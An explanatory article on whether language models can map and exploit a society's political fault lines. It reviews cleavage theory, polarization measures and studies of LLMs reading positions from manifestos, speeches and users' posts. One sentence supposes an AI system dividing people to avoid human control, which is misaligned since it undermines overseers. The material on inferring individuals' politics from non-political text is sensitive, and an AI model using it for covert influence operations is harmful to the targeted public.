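# Can AI systems map a society's political divisions well enough to exploit them?

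## What a political fault line is and what mapping one requires

A political fault line is a division within a society that can lead to lasting conflict, such as one between religions, between classes, between the capital and the provinces, or between people who disagree about what their nation is. Historians, pollsters and party strategists have long mapped these lines from censuses, election returns and interviews, which are slow and expensive to collect. A language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text) can work from what people write in public, and can process far more of it than any research team could read. Could it accurately map who disagrees with whom, about what, and how strongly? And would the map help someone who wanted to split the society, or only someone who wanted to understand it?

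The answer matters for AI risk mainly because of misuse. A foreign government or domestic faction that wants to weaken an opponent has to know which disputes to inflame, and that knowledge has usually come from people who know the country and speak its languages. If a model can supply it, more actors can try. A less immediate worry is that an AI system might pursue its own goals and try to avoid human control, which would be easier if the people who could stop it were divided. Mediators, journalists and ordinary political parties looking for voters can also use these maps, so an accurate map is not in itself a sign of danger.

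### Cleavages

Political scientists call the most durable fault lines cleavages. Lipset and Rokkan (1967), in *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments*, traced the parties of Western Europe to four of them. Two came from the building of centralised states, which they called the National Revolution. Governments that standardised language and administration met resistance from minorities in the provinces (centre against periphery), and they clashed with churches over marriage, charity and above all children's education (state against church). The Industrial Revolution added two more, setting landed interests against industrialists and workers against employers. These conflicts also produced organisations. Dutch Catholics and orthodox Protestants each built a separate network of associations. Church movements like these ran their own schools, trade unions, newspapers and sports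 clubs, so a member could live mostly among fellow believers.

Lipset and Rokkan held that only some social divisions become political ones. Farmers and city dwellers had opposing interests across Europe, but this opposition produced distinct agrarian parties in the Nordic countries and rarely produced parties of its own in France, Italy and Spain. They also held that the party systems of the 1960s still reflected the cleavages of the 1920s. Lybeck (1985) argued in *Is the Lipset-Rokkan Hypothesis Testable?* that they had framed this claim in a way no data could settle.

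By the standard definition, which Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair gave in 1990, a social division is a cleavage when it has a social base, a shared identity and an organisation. *The transformation of cleavage politics* (Kriesi 1998) explains that there must be groups in opposed social positions, their members must think of themselves as a group and be willing to act as one, and some political actor, usually a party, must give their scattered beliefs and experiences a coherent form. A quarrel over where to build an airport normally has none of this. It may be fierce and even decide an election, but the people on each side have little else in common and afterwards go back to their other allegiances. The distinction is a little blurred, however. *Ticking all the boxes?* (Harteveld 2021) counts being a "Remainer", someone who wanted Britain to stay in the European Union, as a social identity,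 even though it grew out of a single question on a ballot.

Crulli and Emanuele (2025), in *Bringing Rokkan into the twenty-first century*, turned the three elements into survey questions and put them to 10,701 people in seven Western European countries. For each of eight conflicts, respondents chose a side, rated how important the conflict was to them, reported how close they felt to others on that side, and named the party that could credibly represent it. Class conflict passed every test. About three-quarters of respondents sided with workers against employers, and 74 per cent of those identified with workers as a group. The conflict between town and country failed the test of party representation. Of the people who sided with rural areas, 69 per cent identified with them, but when asked which party could represent that side, they most commonly answered that none could. Crulli and Emanuele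 call a division with a social base and an identity but no party a latent cleavage. Their figures may somewhat overstate the strength of the conflicts, because the questions began by telling respondents that many people believe such a conflict exists. Still, anyone who mapped these countries from party programmes alone could easily miss the rural grievance, since no party has adopted it as its cause.

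The newest proposed fault line concerns national borders. *Cleavage Theory* (Marks, Attewell and colleagues, 2021) describes one side as embracing open societies and international governance, and the other as wanting stronger national control over outside forces. *Cleavage theory meets Europe's crises* (Hooghe and Marks, 2017) traces the division to reforms of the early 1990s that eased trade and migration and moved authority from national governments to bodies such as the European Union. It treats immigration, European integration and trade as parts of one "transnational" cleavage, with radical right parties at one pole and green parties at the other. Kriesi's work emphasizes winners and losers, with highly educated people supporting the opening of borders far more than unskilled workers do. *How does the education cleavage stack up against classic cleavages* (Hooghe and Marks, 2024) finds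 that, by its measure, education now structures the vote for radical right and green parties as strongly as social background structured the social democratic vote in the 1950s.

Crulli and Emanuele doubt that this is a single division. In their survey, attitudes to immigration, LGBTQ+ rights and the environment were linked, both in the kinds of people who held them and in the parties those people trusted. Economic attitudes did not fit this pattern. Respondents who sided with unskilled workers, the supposed losers of globalisation, tended to name radical left and green parties as credible, which put them politically close to the cosmopolitans. Yet research on party positions has found that culturally conservative parties usually favour trade protection too. If both results are right, a map based on what parties publish will differ from one based on what citizens think, even if both maps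 are accurate.

Even a strong cleavage is a poor guide to how individuals vote. Hooghe and Marks cite a study of 15 democracies during what they call the golden age of cleavage voting, the period that the theory fitted best. In the median country, occupation explained 4.9 per cent of the variation in party choice and religion explained 8.0 per cent. In Britain, roughly a third of manual workers backed the Conservatives or the Liberals in the two decades from 1950.

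### Divisions that cross and divisions that stack

An old line of thought holds that a country's stability depends less on which divisions it has than on how they fit together. Take an invented country of 1,000 voters. Parties A and B have 500 supporters each, and half of all voters live in towns. Those totals are compatible with very different societies:

| | A, urban | A, rural | B, urban | B, rural | Phi |
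|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Reinforcing | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 0.8 |

In the cross-cutting case, a voter's address gives no clue to the voter's party. In the reinforcing case, nine out of ten urban voters support A and nine out of ten rural voters support B. The phi correlation puts a number on the difference. Call the four cells, from left to right, a, b, c and d. Then

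φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Each bracket under the square root equals 500, so the denominator is 250,000 in both cases. With 250 voters in every cell, ad and bc are equal, so phi is 0. With cells of 450, 50, 50 and 450, the numerator is 202,500 − 2,500 = 200,000, so phi is 0.8.

In 1970, Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proposed a measure that is easier to picture. It is the share of all pairs of people who are on the same side of one division and on opposite sides of the other. That share is about half in the cross-cutting country and 18 per cent in the reinforcing country.

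The idea that crossing memberships hold a society together goes back at least to the sociologist Georg Simmel in 1908. Gordon, Landa and Le Bihan (2015), in *Crosscutting Cleavages and Political Conflict*, distinguish two mechanisms in the later literature. Lipset stressed the effect on people with conflicting loyalties. A rural supporter of A has neighbours who vote for B, hears their arguments, and has some interest in limiting the conflict. Robert Dahl stressed the effect on losers. If a group's opponents over schools may later be its allies over farm prices, it need not expect permanent exclusion from power and so has little reason to give up on elections. Lee (2021), in *Crosscutting Cleavages, Political Institutions, and Democratic Resilience in the United States*, likewise argues that cross-cutting divisions long moderated American party conflict.

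Later work accepts only parts of this. A majority can go on excluding a minority even where divisions cross, and the crossing doesn't help much if nobody cares about the second division. Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle argued that the second division must be salient, meaning that it matters to people at the time, whereas Dahl thought that crossing divisions calm conflict only if some matter less than others.

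In Gordon and colleagues' model, three equal factions hold positions on two issues, drawn as points on a grid. The two closest factions form a government and set policy halfway between them, and the third faction's loss is proportional to its distance from that policy. If A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 1) and C at (−2, 2), A and B govern and C's loss is about 2.9. If C moves to (0, 4), it agrees with A completely on the first issue, so the Rae–Taylor measure rises from zero to one third. But C's loss also rises, to about 3.5, because C is now much further from the policy on the second issue. Other moves reduce the loss, as the classic theory predicts. The theory therefore needs a map that records how far apart the sides are, as well as which side people are on.

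Their historical example is the United States of the 1830s and 1840s, where the main parties fought over tariffs and banking. Slavery cut across that division because the Whig party included both supporters and opponents of slavery. When slavery displaced economics as the main issue in the 1850s, the Whigs collapsed, the Republicans replaced them, and the divisions no longer crossed. Civil war came seven years later. The cross-cutting divisions had moderated conflict, but they had also left a major party split internally. Such divisions may thus make a country calmer while making a particular party easier for someone to break up.

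Statistical work on civil wars mostly supports the classic view that cross-cutting divisions reduce conflict, but with conditions. Selway (2010), in *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset*, found that the degree to which ethnic and religious lines cross was a significant determinant of whether wars begin, but in combination with how ethnically fragmented the country is. Gubler and Selway (2012), in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, argue that rebel leaders in highly cross-cutting societies struggle to mobilise because potential fighters identify less with nationalist goals and communicate less within their group. The way divisions overlap may also affect the type of conflict. According to *Ethnicity, class, and civil war* (2016), which uses data on over 100 countries, ethnic conflict is more likely where inequality lies mainly between ethnic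 groups, and class conflict where it lies mainly within them.

### Disagreement and dislike

A map has to distinguish two meanings of "polarization." Issue polarization is how far apart people are on political issues, and affective polarization is how much members of political camps dislike each other. Suppose that A's voters in the invented country average 4 on a ten-point scale of support for farm subsidies and B's voters average 6. That gap could stay the same for ten years while A's voters came to loathe B. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* (2026) describes the two kinds of polarization as only moderately related, and notes that disagreement without hatred can be healthy because it exposes people to other ideas for solving a problem.

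Surveys usually measure dislike with a "feeling thermometer". Respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the score is the rating of their own party minus the rating of the other. According to the University of Arizona's account, Shanto Iyengar, Gaurav Sood and Yphtach Lelkes found that Americans' warmth towards their own party has stayed fairly constant while their dislike of the other has grown. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reported that this dislike had increased again in the 2024 election survey. For text and online behaviour, *Estimating affective polarization on a social network* (2025) defines affective polarization differently, as high when people become more hostile the more they disagree. Under that definition, counting angry posts isn't useful without knowing what the people involved think.

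Harteveld reviewed the literature in 2021 and found more evidence that people increasingly disliked each other than that they were moving apart on the issues. That now looks dated for the United States. *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) tracked American opinion from 1988 to 2024 by grouping respondents with similar answers. According to the University of Cambridge, divisions grew by 64 per cent, almost entirely after 2008 and mostly because liberals became more progressive.

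Harteveld's own study links dislike to the stacking of divisions. Across 119 elections in 40 countries, he measured how closely party identification went with income, education, region and religion. His measure, Cramér's V, is the same size as phi when there are two groups on each side, so the invented country would score 0 in one version and 0.8 in the other. When a country was more sorted than its own average, its parties' supporters also tended to be more hostile. A rise of one standard deviation in sorting went with a rise of 0.37 standard deviations in affective polarization, an association about as large as that of ideological polarization. Yet countries with more sorting on average were not more hostile than countries with less, which may be because the score leaves out divisions that matter in some places, such as ethnicity. Such a score is better suited to following one country over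 time than to ranking countries.

Harteveld says the direction of cause remains open, since people who dislike the other camp may sort themselves away from it. *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (Törnberg, 2022) offers one mechanism for the sorting. In its computer model, people who interact locally settle into a stable patchwork of cross-cutting conflicts, and contact beyond the locality, which digital media encourage, lines those conflicts up along party lines. A simulation can show only that this could happen, but it gives a reason to expect that a country's pattern of divisions may change while someone is mapping it.

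### Four claims in one

People who warn that AI can map and exploit a society's fault lines are making at least four claims together:

1. Models can read positions. From what people write, a model can tell where they stand on a given question.
2. Models can recover how positions fit together: which go with which, whether the divisions cross or stack, and how far apart the camps are.
3. Models can pick out wedge issues, which split one party's supporters while its rival stays fairly united, and grievances, meaning a group's belief that others treat it unfairly.
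4. Knowing these things increases the effect of an influence operation, a coordinated and usually covert attempt to change public opinion or political behaviour.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next, as the step from reading to structure shows. In the reinforcing version of the invented country, a model that is given everyone's location could predict A for urban voters and B for rural ones. It would get 900 of the 1,000 right, which looks like good reading. But the 100 it gets wrong are all of the people who cross the line, so its map has a phi of 1.0, when the true figure is 0.8. A second model, also 90 per cent accurate, makes its mistakes at random, one in ten in every cell, and its map has a phi of 0.64. The two models have the same accuracy score, even though the first exaggerates the division and the second understates it.

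Even a correct structure does not identify a wedge issue. In the cross-cutting country, a dispute between town and countryside splits both parties down the middle. In the reinforcing country, it sets the parties against each other but leaves each fairly united. An operator who wanted to hurt only A would need a third issue, which cannot be identified from the table of party and place. The operator might still find one without a map, by trying many messages and watching which ones caused trouble.

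The fourth claim is a comparison, so it needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose a model found an issue that divides A's supporters. A campaign about it would still have to reach those voters, hold their attention against everything else they read, and change what they think or do. Even a successful campaign would not show that the model helped, because the operators might already have known about the issue from a local newspaper or a published poll. Testing the claim requires comparing the effect of a campaign designed with the model's map to that of an otherwise similar campaign designed without it.

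## Reading political positions from text

The first of those four claims, that a model can read positions, has the longest history, because political scientists were extracting positions from text well before language models existed. At first people did the reading. For the Manifesto Project, the best-known effort, trained coders have sorted each statement in more than 5,000 party manifestos into one of a fixed set of policy categories. Work like this takes decades of labour and millions of dollars, according to *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025). The coders also don't agree with each other very well. In an earlier experiment in which several trained people applied the project's scheme, reliability was typically between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement.

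### Counting words

*Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) introduced a cheaper alternative, Wordscores, which treats manifestos as "data in the form of words" and ignores what the words mean. It starts from reference texts whose positions researchers already agree on. Suppose experts place party A at 2 on a ten-point left–right scale and party B at 8, and the word "pension" appears 30 times per 10,000 words in A's manifesto and 10 times in B's. Someone who comes across the word in one of the two manifestos has a 75 per cent chance of reading A's, so the word's score is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5. A new text's score is the average score of its words, counting each word as often as it appears. Laver and colleagues used the method to replicate published estimates of British and Irish parties' positions on economic and social policy,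 then tried it on German parties.

Everything depends on the reference texts. *L(u)PIN* (2024) notes that political scientists may not agree on which texts to use, and that political vocabulary keeps changing, which makes comparisons over time difficult. Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, did without reference texts and estimated the positions of German parties from 1990 to 2005 using word frequencies alone. Their method, Wordfish, assumes that yᵢⱼ, the number of times word j appears in document i, follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of counts that vary randomly around an expected rate λᵢⱼ:

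yᵢⱼ ~ Poisson(λᵢⱼ)

log λᵢⱼ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ

The first term, αᵢ, allows for the length of the document, since a long manifesto contains more of every word. ψⱼ is how common the word is in general. θᵢ is the document's position, which is what the researcher wants to know, and βⱼ is how strongly the use of the word depends on that position. A word like "the" has a high ψ and a β near zero, because everyone uses it constantly. If a word has a β of 0.7 and an expected count of 10 in a document at position 0, and α is the same for every document, its expected count is about 20 at position +1 and about 5 at position −1, because e^0.7 is about 2. A computer searches for the values of all four terms that best fit the table of counts.

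Because β and θ enter the formula only as a product, reversing the sign of both leaves the fit unchanged. The researcher therefore has to decide afterwards which end is the left. They also have to judge whether the axis reflects left–right position or some other difference between the documents. Political scientists call an axis that they infer from patterns, rather than observe directly, a latent dimension. *Wordkrill* (2025) extends the formula to several dimensions.

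Word counts can mislead when meaning depends on more than vocabulary. *Political Text Scaling Meets Computational Semantics* (2019) points out that texts can share most of their words but take opposite positions, or share few and take similar ones. "Migrants cause crime" and "Migrants do not cause crime" differ by only two words. Intensity is also hard to measure this way. Benoit and colleagues compare a sentence from *Das Kapital*, in which capital lives like a vampire by sucking living labour, with a promise by Britain's Liberal Democrats to hold an independent review of how to set a living wage. Both side with workers, and any human reader can see that the first is much further left, but word counts would reveal very little of that difference.

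### Stance detection

Placing a whole manifesto on a line also does little to show what a particular person thinks about a particular subject. Stance detection is the task of deciding from a text whether its author is for, against or neutral towards a named target, such as a politician or a tax. Older systems often needed large sets of labelled examples, and they had to be given the target in advance. But people who argue online seldom name their subject, and a post about a court ruling may really be about a president. In a newer version of the task, called target-stance extraction, the system must find the target as well as the stance.

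Togay, Kunneman and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Unpack Complex Political Opinions through Target-Stance Extraction*, tested 21 language models on posts from r/NeutralPolitics, a Reddit forum with strict rules about civility and sources. Three research assistants, after three weeks of training, labelled 1,084 posts in rotating pairs, choosing from 138 targets that ranged from individual politicians to trust in the US military. An expert then checked 200 of the posts on which both annotators had agreed, and these became the test set. OpenAI's o3 model did best when given a few worked examples and a short description of each target, with an F1 score of 0.76 for the target and 0.87 for the stance. (F1 is a measure of classification accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms; 1 is perfect.) The smallest models were very poor at finding targets, and one with four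 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored 0.28.

These results probably overstate the models' performance somewhat, because posts on which two people agree are likely to be easier. The annotators chose the same target and the same stance for only 385 of the 1,084 posts. Togay and colleagues report that the best models also performed well on posts that had divided the annotators, but those posts have no agreed answer to score against.

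Both annotators picked the same target for 568 posts, but they disagreed about the author's stance on 183 of them. In only 34 of those cases did one annotator think the author was in favour and the other think the author was against. In the other 149, they disagreed about whether the author had taken a side at all. It seems that telling supporters from opponents is fairly easy, but even trained readers have trouble telling either from people who are neutral.

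### Parties and politicians

Benoit and colleagues asked language models directly where a party stands. They used 235 manifestos in 21 languages and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Each model read the manifesto in its original language and wrote a 300-to-400-word English summary of its content on one issue. Each model then scored all three summaries on a seven-point scale, or answered "NA" if a summary contained no clear position, which produced nine scores per issue. A second round, with three sample summaries and their expert scores added to the instructions, produced nine more, and the final estimate was the average of up to 18 scores. When the researchers skipped the summaries and asked the models to score the full manifesto, the results were substantially worse.

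For comparison, Benoit and colleagues used surveys in which experts on each country had placed the same parties on the same issues. Experts disagree with each other too, so no method can be expected to match their average perfectly. To estimate how high a correlation a method could realistically reach, they took one of the surveys, randomly split each country's experts into two groups, and correlated the groups' averages, repeating this 1,000 times. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together.

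| Issue | Models with experts | Experts with other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and public services | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Social policy | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| European Union | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Decentralisation | 0.49 | 0.78 |

On the first five issues, the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. They clearly failed on decentralisation, and the reason seems to lie in the manifestos. Nearly all of them favour handing some power to the regions and almost none oppose it, a pattern that also appears in the Manifesto Project's hand-coded data. The experts nevertheless spread the parties across the whole scale, so they must have been using something other than the manifestos. In a summary for the *American Journal of Political Science*, which published the article, Benoit and colleagues suggest that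 parties avoid stating unpopular positions. The same thing happened to a lesser degree with the environment. This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for political divisions, because a position that a party would rather not publish may well be one that would cause it trouble, and even a better model can't read a position that isn't in the text.

The models also differed in how they handled issues that a manifesto didn't mention. About 31 per cent of the possible scores on immigration were missing, against 8 per cent on taxes and spending. GPT-4o's summaries led to the fewest missing scores, because GPT-4o was more inclined to infer a likely position from the party's general ideology. Such guesses will usually be right about typical parties but will tend to be wrong about parties that combine positions in unusual ways. Those combinations make divisions cross, so a map with many such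 guesses would make a country's divisions look more neatly stacked than they are.

The models might have remembered where experts place each party instead of working it out from the text. Benoit and colleagues removed party names from the summaries, had GPT-4o score them again, and found a correlation of 0.99 with the original scores. This suggests that the scoring step didn't rely on party names, but memory could still have influenced the summaries, because the models wrote them after reading the full manifestos with the names included. The models' failure on decentralisation is better evidence against memorisation, since a model repeating expert opinion from memory should have done as well there as on other issues.

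The analysis did not require privileged access. The combined scores from three models that anyone can download, made by DeepSeek, Meta and Google, correlated at 0.92 or more with those from the original three models on every issue except decentralisation, where the correlation was 0.78. According to Benoit and colleagues, individual researchers can now do in days, for hundreds of dollars, analyses similar to those that took the older projects decades.

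A faster method could be to skip the documents and ask a model what it already knows. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, tested seven models this way on eight parties in Japan and South Korea and ten policy issues. They checked the answers against the Manifesto Project's data, which record how much of its manifesto a party devoted to an issue. The data therefore measure how much a party emphasises an issue, regardless of which side it takes. In one task, the models compared a country's four main parties and named the one that emphasised the issue most. In the other, they placed a single party at one of four levels, from "not really addressed" to "core priority". The main results exclude one issue because its category in the data means nearly the opposite of what its name suggests.

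The models were much better at comparing parties than at rating how much priority a party gave an issue. In comparisons, they named the right party 58.1 per cent of the time, whereas always naming the same party would have been right 22.2 per cent of the time at best. They chose the correct priority level only 22.4 per cent of the time, less than the 37.9 per cent they would have scored by always answering "not a stated priority". With credit for near misses, they scored 58.8 per cent, but the best constant answer scored 80.7 per cent. Most of their errors overstated an issue's priority. They called an issue a moderate or core priority in 72.2 per cent of cases, when the true figure was 33.7 per cent.

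Attia and Chudziak's explanation is that people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another, but rarely state what percentage of a manifesto is about welfare. A model trained on such text can learn the order of the parties without learning the quantities. When they put the correct levels into the prompt, accuracy rose to 95.6 per cent. This shows that the models could use the scale, but the test was easy because the prompt contained the answers. The results cover two countries and a single kind of question. If they hold more widely, a map drawn from a model's memory would be decent at ranking parties but unreliable about the distances between them, which matter, as the three-faction example in the previous section showed.

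Benoit and colleagues compared manifestos with outside experts' opinions. *Speech-Based Measurement of Polarization Using Text-as-Data* (Engström, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026) compares what politicians say in public with what they say in private. Sweden's members of parliament regularly complete a survey rating policy proposals from 1 (very good) to 5 (very bad). For seven of these surveys between 1998 and 2022, the researchers found the three passages most relevant to each proposal in each member's speeches from the preceding year. A language model then chose the survey answer that best fitted those passages, with "no opinion" as an option. The proposals concerned nuclear power, NATO, defence spending and refugees. The researchers averaged the results by party, so the study shows how well the method works for parties but not for individual members.

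Across 212 combinations of party, year and issue, the rank correlation between positions estimated from speeches and survey answers was 0.89 for GPT-4.1, 0.87 for GPT-5-mini, 0.66 for the small Qwen3 model and 0.44 for Mistral-Small. GPT-4.1's estimates were off by about half a point on the five-point scale, on average. Relying on either of the weaker models would have suggested that Swedish parties mostly agreed. In the surveys, the left and right blocs were 1.61 points apart on average. GPT-4.1 put them 1.57 points apart, compared with 0.65 for Mistral-Small and 0.47 for Qwen3.

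Even the best model did not reliably track changes over time. GPT-4.1's estimates of polarization on refugees rose and fell almost perfectly with the surveys, with a correlation of 0.96, but the correlation was only 0.21 on NATO and roughly zero on nuclear power. These figures are rough because they rest on only seven surveys, but they suggest that a method can get the average level of division right and still miss when division grows.

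GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini also placed nearly all parties somewhat higher on the scale than the surveys did. Engström and colleagues interpret this as politicians sounding more extreme in debate than they are in private, perhaps because of party discipline. That is plausible, but the evidence for it isn't strong. A higher number means more opposition to a proposal, which doesn't necessarily mean a more extreme position, and by the study's own measures the parties were slightly closer together in the speeches than in the surveys.

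### Ordinary users

Parties publish manifestos to make their positions known, and politicians give speeches for much the same reason. Most people do neither, so a model mapping a society from public text would have to infer their views from writing that is mainly about other things.

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two groups of Americans. The first was 3,511 users of the debating site Debate.org who identified on their profiles as Republicans or Democrats. Together they had written 22,265 arguments on topics from politics to fashion. The second was about 2,000 Reddit users, half from the forum r/Conservative and half from r/democrats. Reddit users don't list a party, so the researchers picked people whose comments in one of these forums had received more upvotes than downvotes. They then collected up to 100 of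 each person's recent comments in other forums and combined each person's comments from the same forum into one text.

Two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, read each text, answered "Republican" or "Democratic", and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. On single texts, where random guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.5, GPT-4o scored only 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. But the confidence ratings were informative. GPT-4o did no better than chance where it was least confident and scored above 0.8 where it was most confident.

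Because people write more than one thing, Lee and colleagues tried keeping only the texts on which the model was most confident about a given person, then taking a majority vote of its predictions. For Reddit users, using only text from forums outside the politics category, this raised GPT-4o's score from 0.606 to 0.799. On Debate.org, the same method gave a score of 0.685 for non-political topics, a smaller improvement. Most of what people write reveals little about their politics, but a person who writes enough will eventually write something that does.

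The figure of 0.799 needs some care because GPT-4o sorted the Reddit forums into topics from their descriptions, and those it classed as non-political included news forums, r/atheism and a forum for complaining about the older generation. In a test on half of the users, the researchers used a separate classifier to remove texts that looked political, and GPT-4o scored 0.722 on Reddit and 0.670 on Debate.org. In another test, which used a fifth of the data at a time, the same method scored lower on Reddit, at 0.689, probably because there were fewer texts per person to choose from. All of these scores are well above chance.

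How much of this is new? Lee and colleagues also trained conventional classifiers, such as logistic regression, on 80 per cent of the labelled texts and tested them on the rest. On single non-political texts the best of these scored 0.612 on Debate.org and 0.579 on Reddit, against 0.619 and 0.606 for GPT-4o in the same test. The difference on Debate.org was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's lead was larger when the researchers combined texts by user, but much of that came from the confidence ratings, which they did not use for the older methods. With a plain majority vote for both, the scores on non-political Reddit text were 0.642 for GPT-4o and 0.619 for the best conventional classifier. (Some conventional classifiers, logistic regression among them, do produce probabilities that could have played the same role.)

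So GPT-4o identifies political positions only a little better than the older methods. But those methods need thousands of texts by people whose politics the researcher already knows, and GPT-4o needed none. This advantage may not matter much in a well-studied country like the United States, where labelled data are easy to find. It would matter more in a country where nobody has collected such data, but Lee and colleagues used only English text by Americans, so their results can't show that the method would work there.

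Some topics revealed people's politics far more than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 from what users wrote about religion, almost as high as the 0.750 it scored from what they wrote about politics. Science and health were also revealing, at 0.698 and 0.687, while sports, music, fashion and films revealed much less. The ranking of topics was similar across the two sites and the two models, which suggests that it reflects something about how Americans talk more than the quirks of one model. Topics tended to be more revealing if their content resembled political discussion, or if the people who discussed them also discussed politics.

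The researchers then looked at which words appeared in the texts GPT-4o was confident about. Many were predictable, such as "tax", "abortion" and "climate". Others were cultural, including "Tesla" in discussions of cars, "boomer" in entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in music. Democrats used some of these words much more than Republicans did, and a word-count method could have exploited that. But the two parties' supporters used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so in Wordfish these words would have a β close to zero and contribute almost nothing. GPT-4o was confident about texts that contained them and was usually right, so it was presumably using what people said about abortion, which is the kind of information that word counts discard.

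GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024, and a model current in late 2026 would probably do better, though it is hard to say by how much. In Togay and colleagues' test without examples or extra information, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were slightly better than GPT-4.1 at judging stance and slightly worse at finding the target. In the Swedish study, GPT-5-mini did a little worse than the older but larger GPT-4.1. Better models should pick up fainter political signals, but some text, such as a comment about how to fix a gearbox, may not contain any.

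### People on neither side

Everyone in Lee and colleagues' sample was a Republican or a Democrat, at least by the researchers' labels, and the models had to choose one or the other. In a whole society many people are neither. Suppose that the invented country's 1,000 adults consist of 300 supporters of A, 300 supporters of B and 400 people who support no party, some of whom have mixed views and some of whom don't care. A classifier is right about 80 per cent of partisans, which is roughly what GPT-4o achieved on Reddit at its best. It has only two labels to give, and it divides the 400 evenly between them:

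| | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| 300 supporters of A | 240 | 60 |
| 300 supporters of B | 60 | 240 |
| 400 supporters of neither | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

Only 480 of the 1,000 labels are right. Of the 500 people labelled A, only 240 support A, so a campaign that wrote to all 500 would mostly reach people who don't. The errors could also favour one party. If the classifier labelled three-quarters of the unaffiliated as supporters of A, it would report 600 people for A and 400 for B in a country where the parties are tied.

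The map would also be wrong about the kind of division the country has. Suppose A's supporters average 4 on a ten-point scale of support for farm subsidies, B's average 6, and everyone else averages 5. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to people's views on farming, the 500 people labelled A average 4.64 and the 500 labelled B average 5.36. The map then shows a gap of 0.72 points between the parties, when the true gap is 2. It depicts a country where everybody has taken a side and the sides hardly differ, although four people in ten have no side and the two parties' supporters are much further apart than the map shows.

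The obvious remedy is to let the model decline to answer. *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (2026) uses a prompt with three options, left, right and unknown, and adds a profile of the user drawn from earlier posts. Engström and colleagues' "no opinion" option and the "NA" in Benoit and colleagues' study serve the same purpose. But a model that can decline may miss many partisans. Suppose a more cautious classifier labels only half of the invented country's partisans, gets 90 per cent of those right, and wrongly assigns a party to 40 of the 400 others. It assigns 340 labels, of which 270, or 79 per cent, are correct. But it correctly identifies only 270 of the country's 600 partisans, and they are likely to be the ones who talk about politics most openly.

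A model's confidence ratings may not do the sorting well. In Lee and colleagues' study, high confidence went with high accuracy among people who had a party. But someone with no party can also write about abortion or the minimum wage, and the study doesn't show how confident GPT-4o would have been about that person. Such people are not rare. When Togay and colleagues drew posts at random from r/NeutralPolitics, a forum for discussing politics, most were ordinary conversation with no political content, and they had to use a language model to find enough political posts to label.

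## Who is missing from public text

Suppose a model could read every post in the invented country and never mistake an author's position. Its map could still be badly wrong, because some people write far more than others. As before, A and B have 300 supporters each, and 400 adults support neither party. On the ten-point scale of support for farm subsidies, A's supporters average 4 and B's average 6. But each party now has 60 fervent supporters who post constantly:

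| | People | Position | Posts per person each month | Total posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fervent A | 60 | 1 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Moderate A | 240 | 4.75 | 1 | 240 |
| Neither | 400 | 5 | 0.3 | 120 |
| Moderate B | 240 | 5.25 | 1 | 240 |
| Fervent B | 60 | 9 | 20 | 1,200 |

The average post by a supporter of A is at about 1.6 and the average post by a supporter of B is at about 8.4. The map shows a gap of 6.75 points, when the true gap is 2, because the 120 fervent partisans wrote 80 per cent of the text but are only 12 per cent of the population. Counting each author once would give the correct gap, but only because every partisan in this example posts something.

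### From a population to a feed

Many people post nothing, including those who don't use social media. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, compared two waves of a large, nationally representative survey of American citizens. Between 2020 and 2024, the share using no social media rose by about 12 percentage points among people aged 65 and over, and by about 7 points among those under 30. Any single platform has fewer users than social media as a whole. Roughly 23 per cent of American adults used Twitter, according to The Media Leader's *Pew*, which covers a study of tweets from 2020 and 2021.

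Most people who do have an account rarely post. Among American adults on Twitter, a quarter of users wrote 97 per cent of the posts, according to The Hill's *25 percent of adult Twitter users responsible for 97 percent of posts*. Poor internet access can't be the main reason, because the pattern also appears in South Korea, one of the best-connected countries. In *Disproportionate Voices*, Kim and Noh (2025) analysed 260 million comments that about 6.2 million users left on Naver News, the country's largest news platform, from 2008 to 2020. The most active tenth of commenters wrote half of the comments, and the least active half wrote 15 per cent. These figures exclude readers who never commented. The imbalance was largest for political news, and it grew in the weeks before major political events.

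Political posting on Twitter was also concentrated among a small group of users. Pew Research Center (2019) found that 6 per cent of American adults with public accounts wrote 73 per cent of the tweets that mentioned national politics, while the median user wrote none.

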